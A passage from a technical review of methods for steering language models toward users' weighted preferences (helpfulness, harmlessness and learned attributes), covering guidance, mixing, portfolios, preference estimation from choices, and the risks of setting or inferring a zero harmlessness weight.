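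Carleton and colleagues ran the widest set of baselines, on Llama-2 7B and 13B. MAVIS's front went further than those of merging and mixing on both sizes, and it matched or exceeded retraining on 7B, the only size where they tried it. They also asked Qwen 2.5 72B to choose between answers written with equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness. The table gives the share of comparisons that MAVIS won:

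| MAVIS against | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewarded Soups | 67.5% | 62% |
| Policy mixing | 56.5% | 59.5% |
| MOODPO | 35.5% | 62% |

Each figure comes from 100 prompts, judged in both orders, so the standard error is between 3.5 and 5 points. The lead over merging is real, but the lead over mixing on 7B could be chance.

MOODPO clearly won on the 7B model. Its Pareto front matched or passed MAVIS's in some tests, but its output changed far less when the objective weights changed. A judge given only answers generated with equal weights can't detect this.

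Part of MAVIS's lead over merging and mixing comes from the single-objective PPO models that both methods start from. MAVIS had a higher reward than those models in eight of ten single-objective tests, mostly at a similar or lower KL divergence. For humour on the 7B model, the rewards were almost the same, but PPO's KL divergence was 10.4 and MAVIS's was 3.8. Merging or mixing weaker single-objective models will usually give weaker results on combined objectives too. The rule for adding training rounds also favours MAVIS, because rounds were added until it beat the baselines.

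The comparison with PARM is cleaner in one respect, because Carleton and colleagues report the KL divergence at every weight setting:

| Helpfulness weight | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PARM | 43.6 | 35.7 | 28.6 | 29.9 | 26.8 | 23.0 | 23.3 |
| MAVIS | 40.1 | 36.6 | 27.1 | 30.4 | 26.4 | 19.9 | 17.7 |

MAVIS had the wider Pareto front. Greater departure from the base model can't explain this, because the two methods' departures are within 1.5 of each other at the middle settings and MAVIS's is smaller at both ends. But MAVIS used much more computation per token, and the judge's comparison at equal weights was nearly tied.

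Retraining should be the upper limit in all these tests, because it optimises the weighted reward directly. Mixing and MAVIS sometimes beat it, which suggests that the PPO runs stopped well short of p_w, so matching a retrained model is weaker evidence than it sounds. Merging did worse than mixing or guidance in all four groups' tests, but every group was promoting a rival method.

### Switching between models at each token

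*Collab* (Chakraborty, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) picks each token from one of several aligned models instead of blending their probabilities. At each step, every model proposes its ten most likely tokens. For each proposed token, *Collab* estimates the reward if the model that proposed it also wrote the rest of the response, and subtracts a penalty for that model's KL divergence from a reference model. It appends the token with the highest result, and all the models continue from the new text.

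The method needs a target reward, which scores finished responses, but it doesn't require knowing what the models were trained on. A developer could use a weighted sum of several rewards as the target. The estimates are defined as averages over continuations, so with two models and ten candidates each, sampling even one continuation per candidate requires generating 20 continuations for every token.

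Chakraborty and colleagues bound the loss by three terms, which are the largest difference between the target reward and the reward behind the closest model, and two KL penalties. For a target with equal weights on two objectives, that difference is half the largest gap between the two rewards. In the example of the blunt and careful responses, the difference is 1, while the responses' weighted rewards are only 1 and 2. The guarantee is weakest where the objectives conflict, which is where a user's weights matter most.

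Across seven test setups, GPT-4 rated Collab's answers as good as or better than the alternatives' between 50% and 74% of the time. The alternatives were each model alone with reward-guided decoding and the best of several answers drawn from the models. Ties count in Collab's favour, so at 50% it lost half the comparisons. Switching between models helped when they had different strengths and did poorly when they were similar. Chakraborty and colleagues tested one target reward at a time and didn't compare Collab with mixing, merging or guidance by separate scores.

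### A small portfolio of trained models

Retraining becomes more practical if a few models can serve every user. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, choose such a set with an algorithm called PALM. They measure a model π at weights w by its average weighted reward minus its penalty for leaving the base model, J_w(π). A portfolio is good enough if, for every w, at least one of its models satisfies

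J_w(π) ≥ (1 − ε) × (the best possible J_w) − δ

A few models can be enough because J_w(π) is linear in the weights, so a developer who has measured a model's average rewards and KL divergence can calculate its score at any other weights. In the blunt and careful example at beta = 1, three models trained at helpfulness weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 come within 4% of the best possible score at every weight. A single model trained at equal weights falls 30% short of the best possible score for a user who cares only about harmlessness.

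PALM works in three stages:

1. It lays out a grid of weight settings. The spacing between values is proportional to the weight itself, except near zero, where it is fixed. An evenly spaced grid would treat a weight of 0.05 and a weight of 0.1 as neighbours, although one is twice the other.
2. It trains models only where it needs them. For each grid point it keeps an upper bound on the best possible score and the best score that any existing model achieves. It trains a new model at a point where the gap is too large, updates the bounds everywhere, and stops when no such point remains.
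3. It removes models whose grid points the others already cover.

The example shows how the second stage saves work. The best possible score is a convex function of the weights, so between two trained settings it can't exceed the straight line joining their scores. With models trained at 0.2 and 0.8, the best score at equal weights is at most 1.46, and the better of the two models scores 1.17. A developer who wants to be within 10% of the best score has to train a third model at equal weights. That model scores 1.30, and no further training is necessary.

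Kim and colleagues prove that the portfolio has at most

k × (2 + (6/μ) × log(1/α))^(k − 1)

models, where μ and α set the tolerances and ε is at most 2μ. At μ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, the limit is 557 models for two objectives and about 230,000 for three. The theorem therefore doesn't promise a small portfolio at useful tolerances, and the savings come from the search and the pruning. In their experiments, PALM's portfolios generally came closer to the best scores than portfolios of the same size at evenly spaced or random weights. They tested this with full fine-tuning, with LoRA and with policy mixing.

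The guarantee is relative to the best model the training method can produce, so it does not make up for weaknesses in PPO or mixing. It also covers only the combined score, so a user whose nearest model is within 4% overall could still get noticeably less harmlessness than their weights imply.

Portfolios are useful for guided models too. Changing a guide's weights takes no training, but a developer can't review the output at every possible setting. A portfolio is a short list of settings that the developer can inspect and users can choose from.

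### Choosing an approach

If the base model is too large to fine-tune, or can't be changed because several products share it, guidance and weak-to-strong mixing are the only options. PARM had the better results of the methods tested on a 65B base, and it adds only one small model to each decoding step. It suits a fixed list of objectives. If objectives will be added or removed, separate reward models or value functions avoid retraining, but the developer should calibrate their scales before comparing them with other methods.

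The case for guidance is weaker if the base model has around seven billion parameters and the developer can fine-tune it. Mixing takes less arithmetic than GenARM in that case, and the evidence doesn't clearly show which gives better answers. Mixing is also the natural choice when suitable aligned models with a common tokenizer already exist, because it needs no training. Collab is worth trying in that situation only if slow answers are acceptable and the developer has a reward model for the goal.

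For heavy traffic, an approach that runs one model per token is hard to beat on serving cost. A portfolio fits if users' preferences fall into a few groups, and per-setting retraining is enough if the developer wants a single compromise for everyone. A conditioned fine-tuned model covers all preference weights at the same speed, but MOODPO's results are a reason to check that its output changes with those weights. Merging is the easiest to try once a developer has the fine-tuned models, so it makes a reasonable baseline. Comparing it with mixing the same models immediately shows how much quality the averaging has lost.

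## Finding a user's weights from choices and past text

Few people can give their weights as numbers, and their descriptions of themselves don't help much. *Drift* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested such descriptions using PRISM, a dataset in which real people choose between model responses. Given what some of these people had written about themselves and their preferences, GPT-4 Turbo predicted their choices correctly about 57% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Most methods therefore estimate the weights from people's choices.

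### Logistic regression on choices

Suppose a user picks one of two responses, and a scoring model for each objective has scored both. Let d_i be the chosen response's score on objective i minus the rejected one's. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of this choice is

σ(w_1 d_1 + … + w_k d_k)

The estimated weights minimise the usual loss for preference pairs over all the user's choices. This is logistic regression on the score differences. The scoring models stay fixed, so the regression fits only k numbers per user.

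For example, suppose a user makes three choices and the weights sum to 1:

| Choice | Helpfulness difference | Harmlessness difference | Helpfulness weights that predict it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | above 0.33 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | below 0.67 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | above 0.50 |

If the user never makes a careless choice, the helpfulness weight lies between 0.50 and 0.67. The Bradley-Terry model allows for careless choices, and then the three choices reveal much less:

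| Helpfulness weight | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of all three choices | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

The best estimate of the weight is 0.70, but a user who cares only about harmlessness would make these same choices 6% of the time. The usual 95% interval includes every weight that makes the choices at least 15% as probable as the best estimate does, and here that is every weight from 0 to 1. Pairs are most informative when the user is nearly undecided and the two differences are far apart. Even if every pair is like that, with differences 3 points apart, a standard error of 0.1 takes about 45 choices and one of 0.05 takes about 180.

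If the weights don't have to sum to 1, the regression has no finite solution. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 predict all three choices, but 6 and 4 fit them better, and 60 and 40 fit better still. A developer can fix this by starting from the weights of a typical user. If the prior is bell-shaped, centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the three choices move the estimate only to 0.53. For a user with no history, the max-min rule described earlier is an alternative.

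### Drift: attribute prompts as scoring models

Drift avoids training a scoring model for each objective. It uses a small language model, π, and a list of about 40 attributes such as "formal", "concise" and "empathetic". Each attribute has its own system prompt. The neutral prompt s_0 is "You are an AI assistant", and the prompt for emotion, for example, is "You are an emotional AI assistant". The score of a response y for attribute i is

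log π(y | x, s_i) − log π(y | x, s_0)

This is positive if the attribute prompt makes the response more likely. To fit the weights, Drift adds up each attribute's score differences over the user's choices, giving a total D_i, and rescales the totals to a vector of length 1:

p_i = D_i / √(D_1² + … + D_k²)

Weights can be negative. In the three-choice example, the totals are 2 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, so Drift would put all the weight on helpfulness. This weighting fails to predict the second choice, whereas weights of 0.6 and 0.4 predict all three.

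The rule differs from logistic regression because Kim and colleagues drop the logistic function from the derivation, on the grounds that it always increases with its input. That step is valid for one choice but not for a sum over several. Near zero, log σ(z) is about −0.69 + z/2, so the rule in effect takes one gradient step of logistic regression from zero weights and stops. This makes it stable with little data but sensitive to the scale of the scores. If an attribute's scores double, logistic regression halves the weight, and the attribute's influence on the text stays the same. In Drift the weight doubles too, so before rescaling the influence quadruples.

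Kim and colleagues also tried a logistic regression, which was unstable and less accurate when data were scarce. But they labelled every chosen response 1 and every rejected one 0 instead of using the differences within pairs, so their result is weak evidence about the estimator above.

When it generates text, Drift keeps the seven attributes with the largest weights, positive or negative. For each one, it subtracts the small model's next-token scores under the neutral prompt from its scores under the attribute prompt, and multiplies the difference by the attribute's weight. It then adds the results to the frozen model's scores. The small model runs eight times per token, which roughly doubles the computation with a 1B small model and an 8B frozen model.

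Testing personalised text is hard because the same people would have to return to judge it. Kim and colleagues instead built a dataset called Perspective from invented personas, with GPT-4 Turbo choosing between responses as each persona would. With over 7,000 examples per persona on average, they could also train an accurate "gold" reward model for each one. They estimated weights from 100 choices and measured how often each method's text beat the unguided model's:

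| Method | Llama 8B, gold reward model | Llama 8B, GPT judge | Gemma 9B, gold reward model | Gemma 9B, GPT judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 48% | 45% | 47% | 46% |
| DPO | 53% | 52% | 52% | 51% |
| DPA, a model fine-tuned to follow attribute weights | 55% | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| ARGS | 51% | 50% | 51% | 51% |
| Best of 10 responses | 53% | 54% | 52% | 53% |
| Drift | 61% | 63% | 62% | 63% |

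Drift clearly outperforms the baselines, but those that depend on a reward model had to train it on the same 100 choices. On Perspective, reward models trained on fewer than 500 examples correctly predicted fewer than 60% of held-out choices. A GPT model playing the persona is also likely to be more consistent than a real person, especially on attributes as easy to name as those in Drift's list.

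For real people, Kim and colleagues tested only prediction, using six PRISM users with 10 to 40 training choices each. Ordinary reward models performed close to chance, while Drift's predictions were still useful.

### EXACT: attributes that depend on the topic

Drift gives each user one set of weights, but people want different things at different times. *EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026) describes an annotator who preferred a plain restatement of a post about wedding invitations and a fuller narrative for one about an insurance claim. If a user wants a harmlessness weight of 0.8 for medical questions and 0.2 for fiction, and asks for both equally often, a pooled estimate settles near 0.5, and more data won't correct it.

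EXACT stores a separate profile for each past choice:

1. It starts with an empty set and tries adding each of 42 attributes, mostly from Drift's list, to the prompt as words.
2. It keeps the attribute that most increases log π(chosen) − log π(rejected), where π is the base model itself.
3. It repeats this until it has three attributes and stores them with the prompt.
4. When a new prompt arrives, it finds the most similar old prompt and appends that prompt's three attributes to the new one.

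Choosing three attributes one at a time takes 123 evaluations per pair of responses, compared with 11,480 for testing every set of three. In a check on real data, this greedy method reached 90% to 97% of the best possible value. Yu and colleagues also prove a lower bound on this ratio, but the proof assumes that adding an attribute never makes the fit worse, which conflicting attributes can violate.

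EXACT estimates which attributes matter to a user, but not how much. It changes the prompt instead of the next-token scores, so the base model runs only once per token, and personalisation takes about 5% of the response time. A developer with one scoring model per objective could use the same retrieval step to estimate a user's weights from their choices on similar prompts.

Yu and colleagues tested prediction on past choices by real annotators in PRISM and in a dataset of Reddit summaries. They sampled ten people for each of three runs, with about 20 choices each in PRISM and between 20 and 100 for summaries, and held out a fifth of each person's choices. The table gives the percentage of held-out choices that each method predicted, for PRISM and then for summaries:

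| Method | Llama-3.1 8B | Gemma-2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user's history in the prompt | 57.2 / 57.5 | 59.3 / 63.6 | 54.8 / 54.0 |
| Drift | 59.0 / 58.7 | 61.3 / 58.2 | 56.2 / 55.6 |
| A reward model for each user | 54.8 / 54.2 | 58.9 / 54.3 | 49.6 / 60.8 |
| EXACT | 66.6 / 65.1 | 65.9 / 66.0 | 66.4 / 60.3 |

Drift did much worse here than in its own paper, though it had only about 16 training choices per person in PRISM. The differences between methods are also less certain than they look. Ten people with four held-out choices each give 40 test cases, so accuracy should vary by about 8 points between runs by chance. The reported standard deviations are never much above 1, and it isn't clear why. EXACT leads on all three models in PRISM, so a real advantage is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

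Without retrieval, EXACT's accuracy on summaries fell from 65.1% to 57.4% with Llama and by similar amounts with the other two models. This supports the claim that preferences depend on the topic, but the version without retrieval was a weak baseline because it used the attributes from the single best-fitting training choice, whereas a fair global profile would use all the choices.

Yu and colleagues evaluated the generated summaries by showing Gemini 3 Flash each annotator's past choices and asking which of two new summaries fitted those choices better. The annotators did not see the new summaries. EXACT's summaries beat the base model's 72% to 78% of the time, compared with 66% to 69% for Drift and 64% to 71% for the per-user reward models.

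### UserAlign: choosing which questions to ask

Drift and EXACT learn from choices that users happened to make, while UserAlign chooses which comparisons to ask the user for (*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025). The model generates a pool of 20 responses (or 40 images), and UserAlign asks the user to compare pairs until it can choose one from the pool. It doesn't guide generation token by token.

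It assumes that the user's preference is a weighted sum of features of the response. For text these were 64 numbers from a general-purpose embedding model, but they could equally be scores from one model per objective. At each step:

1. The program finds the weights that best fit the answers so far, and selects the best response under those weights.
2. It keeps the set of all weights that are still plausible.
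3. It looks for the response that could beat the current best by the largest amount under any plausible weights. This amount is B.
4. If B is at most a threshold, epsilon, it returns the current best. Otherwise it asks the user to compare the two responses and starts again.

If the three choices above are free of error, the helpfulness weight is between 0.50 and 0.67. Suppose the pool has a frank response that scores 3 for helpfulness and 0.5 for harmlessness, and a careful one that scores 1 and 3. At the best estimate of 0.70, the frank response is ahead. At 0.50, the careful one would be ahead by 0.25, so B is 0.25. With epsilon at 0.3, the program returns the frank response. With epsilon at 0.1, it asks the user to compare the two, and the answer shows whether the weight is above or below 0.56.

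Pădurean and colleagues define the plausible weights in two ways. The cautious version keeps all weights whose loss on the user's answers is within a certain margin of the lowest loss. They prove that, with high probability, this version stops after a bounded number of questions and returns a response within epsilon of the best. But with 64 features the margin starts above 660, and under the paper's assumptions each answer adds at most 3.05 to the loss, so this version can't exclude any weights until the user has answered about 440 questions.

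The practical version also discards any weights that disagree with even one answer. A handful of questions is then enough, but the proof no longer applies, and one careless answer can permanently exclude the user's true weights. Pădurean and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that people in a short session usually have clear and stable preferences.

They tested UserAlign on 960 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Some played a persona and others followed their own taste. After 5 and 10 comparisons for food questions, or 10 and 20 for images, participants compared the selected response with the model's default one. The table gives the win rate for people following their own taste, with 120 sessions per figure, or 240 for random choice:

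| Task | Comparisons | Random response | Best fit after random comparisons | UserAlign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Food | 5 | 43.8% | 73.3% | 79.2% |
| Food | 10 | 43.8% | 76.7% | 85.8% |
| Images | 10 | 42.3% | 78.3% | 79.8% |
| Images | 20 | 42.3% | 79.2% | 82.4% |

Most of the gain comes from asking for any comparisons, even random ones. Five random comparisons raised the win rate on food questions by about 30 points, and choosing the comparisons well added another 6. The standard errors were 3 to 4 points, so UserAlign's lead on images could be due to chance, though its lead was larger when people played a persona. Doubling the number of comparisons helped less than the first few did.

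The study fixed the number of comparisons, so Pădurean and colleagues tested the stopping rule only on simulated users. In those simulations, raising epsilon shortened sessions and lowered the win rate, and UserAlign needed fewer comparisons than random selection to reach a given win rate. UserAlign also starts from scratch with each new prompt. Ten comparisons are a lot to ask of someone who wants one dinner idea, but they would be reasonable for setting weights that apply to every later response. There would also be far less to learn with two or three objectives instead of 64 features.

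### Learning what users differ on

A fixed list of objectives may not match the ways in which people actually differ. Reward factorisation learns the objectives from many users at once. It assumes that the reward of user u is

r_u(x, y) = w_u1 × f_1(x, y) + … + w_uJ × f_J(x, y)

where the functions f_1 to f_J are the same for everyone and only the weights belong to the user. The developer trains the functions and the weights together on everybody's choices. For a new user, the functions stay fixed and the developer fits J weights by the logistic regression described above. Pădurean and colleagues list two methods, LoRE and PAL, that train a preference model on many users' comparisons in advance and then learn each new user's weights from a few. To steer a frozen model this way, the developer would also need a version of each f_j that can score unfinished text, such as a value function of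 the kind Han and colleagues train.

The drawback is that the learned functions have no names. A developer can replace f_1 and f_2 with their sum and difference, adjust the weights to match, and get exactly the same rewards. A weight of 0.7 on f_2 therefore has no meaning by itself, so neither the user nor the developer can check whether it reflects something undesirable.

### Weights predicted from the prompt

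The *Preference Orchestrator* of Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) needs no data about the user. A small network reads the prompt and predicts a weight for each objective. Its training data are ordinary preference pairs. For each pair, reward models score the preferred response on every objective, and the target weights are

w_i = exp(r_i / τ) / (exp(r_1 / τ) + … + exp(r_k / τ))

where τ controls how sharply the weights concentrate on the highest score. The idea is that the preferred response shows which objectives mattered for that prompt.

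This formula is doubtful for two reasons. First, a reward's zero point is arbitrary, but it changes the weights. If the preferred response scores 2 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, the weights at τ = 1 are 0.88 and 0.12. Adding 2 to every harmlessness score makes them equal, although the user's preferences have not changed. Second, the formula ignores the rejected response. If a user chooses between two recipes with the same high harmlessness score, harmlessness did not affect the choice, but the formula still gives it weight. Logistic regression avoids both problems because it uses only the differences between the two responses' scores.

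Even so, a Qwen2.5 7B model fine-tuned on UltraFeedback with the predicted weights won 47.3% of its comparisons with GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2, against 41.4% for one fine-tuned with fixed weights. In a second test, the network supplied the weights for training a LLaMA 7B model to follow weights written in its prompt. At equal weights, this model scored 0.57 for harmlessness and 2.10 for helpfulness. Rewards-in-Context, trained with random weights, scored 0.34 and 2.00, and Rewarded Soups scored −0.11 and 0.93.

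Liu and colleagues also offer a theorem that prompt-dependent weights beat fixed ones, but it only bounds each method's shortfall from below, and the shortfall could stay large even if that bound shrinks to zero. In their experiments, they fine-tune the generating model and don't measure any individual user, so for a frozen model the network is best treated as a source of default weights until the user has made some choices.

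### Changing how strongly a stated preference counts

Sometimes the user has said what they want and the model gives it too little attention. REAR, from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), deals with this by scoring a response as

log π(y | x) + λ × (log π(y | x, preference) − log π(y | x))

(omitting a discount on later tokens). The bracket measures how much more likely the response becomes when the stated preference is added to the prompt. This is Drift's attribute score with the user's own words in place of the attribute prompt. At λ = 1 the score is the model's ordinary log-probability with the preference in the prompt, and a larger λ gives the preference more weight.

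In the paper's motivating example, a user asks for enjoyable ways to study maths but dislikes games. Suppose a response that suggests games has a log-probability of −40 without the stated preference and −42 with it, while one that suggests studying with friends has −45 without it and −44 with it. The game response scores higher at λ = 1 (−42 against −44), but the friends response scores higher at λ = 2 (−43 against −44).

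REAR uses this score to choose among complete responses or among branches of a tree search. It needs no training and no past choices, but someone still has to set the weight λ. A λ above 1 also favours responses the model would be unlikely to produce without the preference, so a very high λ can reward odd text. Zhang and colleagues report that, on benchmarks for role-play and for following stated preferences, REAR outperforms two methods that alter next-token probabilities, as well as best-of-N selection in which the model judges its own responses.

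### How the estimates go wrong

If the list of attributes omits something a user cares about, the regression puts the weight on correlated attributes instead. Suppose a user always prefers answers that cite sources, but the list includes "formal" and nothing about sources. Answers with citations tend to be formal, so "formal" gets a high weight, and steering makes the text stiffer without adding citations. In Drift's tests, five attributes with purpose-built training data predicted choices less accurately than the long list of prompts, and shortening the list reduced accuracy more for real people than for personas. The weights can be tested on held-out choices, but with only ten choices the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 16 percentage points, so the test detects only gross failures.

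Attributes can also overlap. Yu and colleagues note that "direct" often goes with "concise". If the score differences of two attributes have a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of each logistic weight is about three times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. The sum of the two weights is still well determined, so this matters only when the two attributes' scores diverge. Drift's rule fits each attribute separately, so two nearly identical attributes both get full weight, which doubles their combined effect. EXACT is less prone to this double counting because, once it has chosen "concise", adding "direct" improves the fit very little.

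A weight can predict a user's choices accurately and still reflect something the user wouldn't endorse. People often choose the answer that agrees with them, and Drift's attributes include "sycophant" and one for an assistant that enjoys conspiracy theories. One PRISM user preferred an answer that was open to the existence of UFOs over a neutral one. Drift's answer to the same question was also more open to the possibility, so the weights changed what the text claimed as well as its style.

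Kim and colleagues point out that a developer can see which attributes are active and block harmful ones before generation. With logistic regression, the developer should keep the unwanted attribute in the fit and set its weight to zero afterwards, because leaving it out would shift its influence onto correlated attributes such as "empathetic".

Moods cause a similar problem. EXACT bases each answer on one earlier choice, so a choice made in a bad temper can affect every later question on that topic. Averaging over several similar prompts would help but would mix topics. Keeping topics separate makes the weights much less precise when the history is small. For example, splitting 44 informative choices among four topics raises the standard error of each weight from 0.1 to 0.2.

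The profile is also sensitive information. Drift's list of attributes includes "collectivist", "hedonist" and "pessimistic", so the weights are a readable guess at someone's outlook. EXACT has to keep the user's old prompts, or at least numerical summaries of them, to find similar ones. Yu and colleagues recommend consent, storing as little as possible, secure storage and a way to opt out. Drift's rule makes it easy to store little, because it needs only the running total D_i for each attribute, and the system can delete the prompts and responses after each update. After deleting them, however, the system can't remove the effect of a single choice if the user asks.

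### Setting the harmlessness weight to zero

The argument for letting users set the harmlessness weight to zero is that they know their own purposes. A novelist, a nurse or a security researcher may need frank answers that a harmlessness model scores low, and a system that ignores their stated weight isn't really letting them choose. A weight of zero also leaves the base model's own safety training in place, since p0 is still a factor in the steered distribution.

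But the other scoring models can counteract that training. In the example with the blunt and careful responses, putting all the weight on helpfulness cut the careful response's share from 20% to 8%, which made the system less cautious than it was with no guidance. The stronger objection is that the weights describe only the user, while the harm may fall on someone else. A user can reasonably accept blunt advice about their own diet, but no one can accept, on a stranger's behalf, the risk that the system helps someone stalk that stranger.

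A harmlessness weight of zero is harder to justify when a system infers it than when the user chooses it, because small samples produce extreme estimates. If the user in the three-choice example had made only the first and third choices, Drift's rule would give a harmlessness weight of −0.55 and steer towards harmful text, even though a user with a harmlessness weight of 0.4 would be expected to make both choices. A system that estimates weights should therefore keep the harmlessness weight above a positive minimum and go lower only when the user asks.

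Forbidding a harmlessness weight of zero achieves little by itself, since 0.01 has almost the same effect. In a weighted sum, enough helpfulness can also outweigh any harm, so protecting other people requires a safeguard outside the sum. Yu and colleagues call for guardrails that apply regardless of personalisation, and Kim and colleagues recommend checking finished responses with a separate safety classifier and rejecting those that fail. With that protection in place, there is a fairly strong case for letting users turn off the rest of the harmlessness objective, such as warnings about risks to themselves.
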